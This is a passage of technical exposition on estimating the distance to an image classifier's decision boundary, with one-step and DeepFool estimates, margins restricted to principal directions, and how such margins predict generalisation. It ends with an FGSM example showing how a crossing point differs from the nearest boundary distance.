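This formula computes $d(x)$ without taking a step or testing whether the class changes at that distance, so $d(x)$ is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true distance to the boundary. Curvature can make it too small or too large, and using a rival class whose boundary isn't the nearest makes it too large.

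An error of the same percentage in every distance wouldn't affect the predictions. If every distance were 30% too long, each logarithm would increase by 0.26 and the fitted constant would absorb the change. It is harder for the constant to absorb an error that varies between networks. Jiang and colleagues found that larger distances generally go with smaller gaps, so the predicted gap will tend to be too small for a network whose distances are overestimated more than usual.

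More accurate distances don't necessarily give better predictions. Mouton, Theunissen and Davel (2023) found in *Input margins can predict generalization too* that distances in the input space failed to predict performance on most tasks in a public collection of 550 networks. The one-step formula gave better predictions than DeepFool, which should get closer to the true distance.

Their explanation is that the nearest boundary usually lies in a direction that has little to do with the data. The border pixels of MNIST images are always black, for example, so a boundary that one can reach only by brightening them says little about new digits. Mouton and colleagues therefore searched only in the three to eight directions along which the training images vary most. Let the rows of $P$ be unit vectors in these directions. The one-step distance becomes

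$$d_P(x) = \frac{f_i(x) - f_j(x)}{\|(\nabla f_i(x) - \nabla f_j(x))\,P^\top\|_2}$$

The restricted estimate can't be shorter than the unrestricted one, because it ignores part of the gradient. A refined version repeats the step in the style of DeepFool and checks every rival class. It generally predicted performance better than the other distance measures tested. An attack that always found the nearest boundary would therefore measure the wrong distance for this purpose. The same objection may apply to boundary volume around training images, which counts a nearby boundary in any direction.

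Accurate unrestricted distances can still be informative when the networks are similar enough. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) tests networks that differ mainly in width. It searches for the nearest boundary with each rival class using a general-purpose optimiser rather than a single gradient, which meant solving 8.9 million problems on 240 processor cores. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had larger average distances and lower error on new images. Burfitt and colleagues' dropout experiments are closer to this setting than to the mixed collection of 550 networks.

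### A crossing, a close point or the nearest distance

The same FGSM result can be good enough for one measurement but not for another. Suppose the nearest boundary is 0.002 from an image, the FGSM ray first crosses a boundary at 0.003, and FGSM takes a fixed step of 0.03 and lands in another class. This is enough for a test of accuracy under attack, which needs only a point on the other side. A fingerprint needs a point close to the boundary, and this one is 0.027 past the crossing, but bisection can bring it back. A measurement of the nearest distance should give 0.002, but bisection along this ray can't give less than 0.003, so correcting the error requires a search in another direction.
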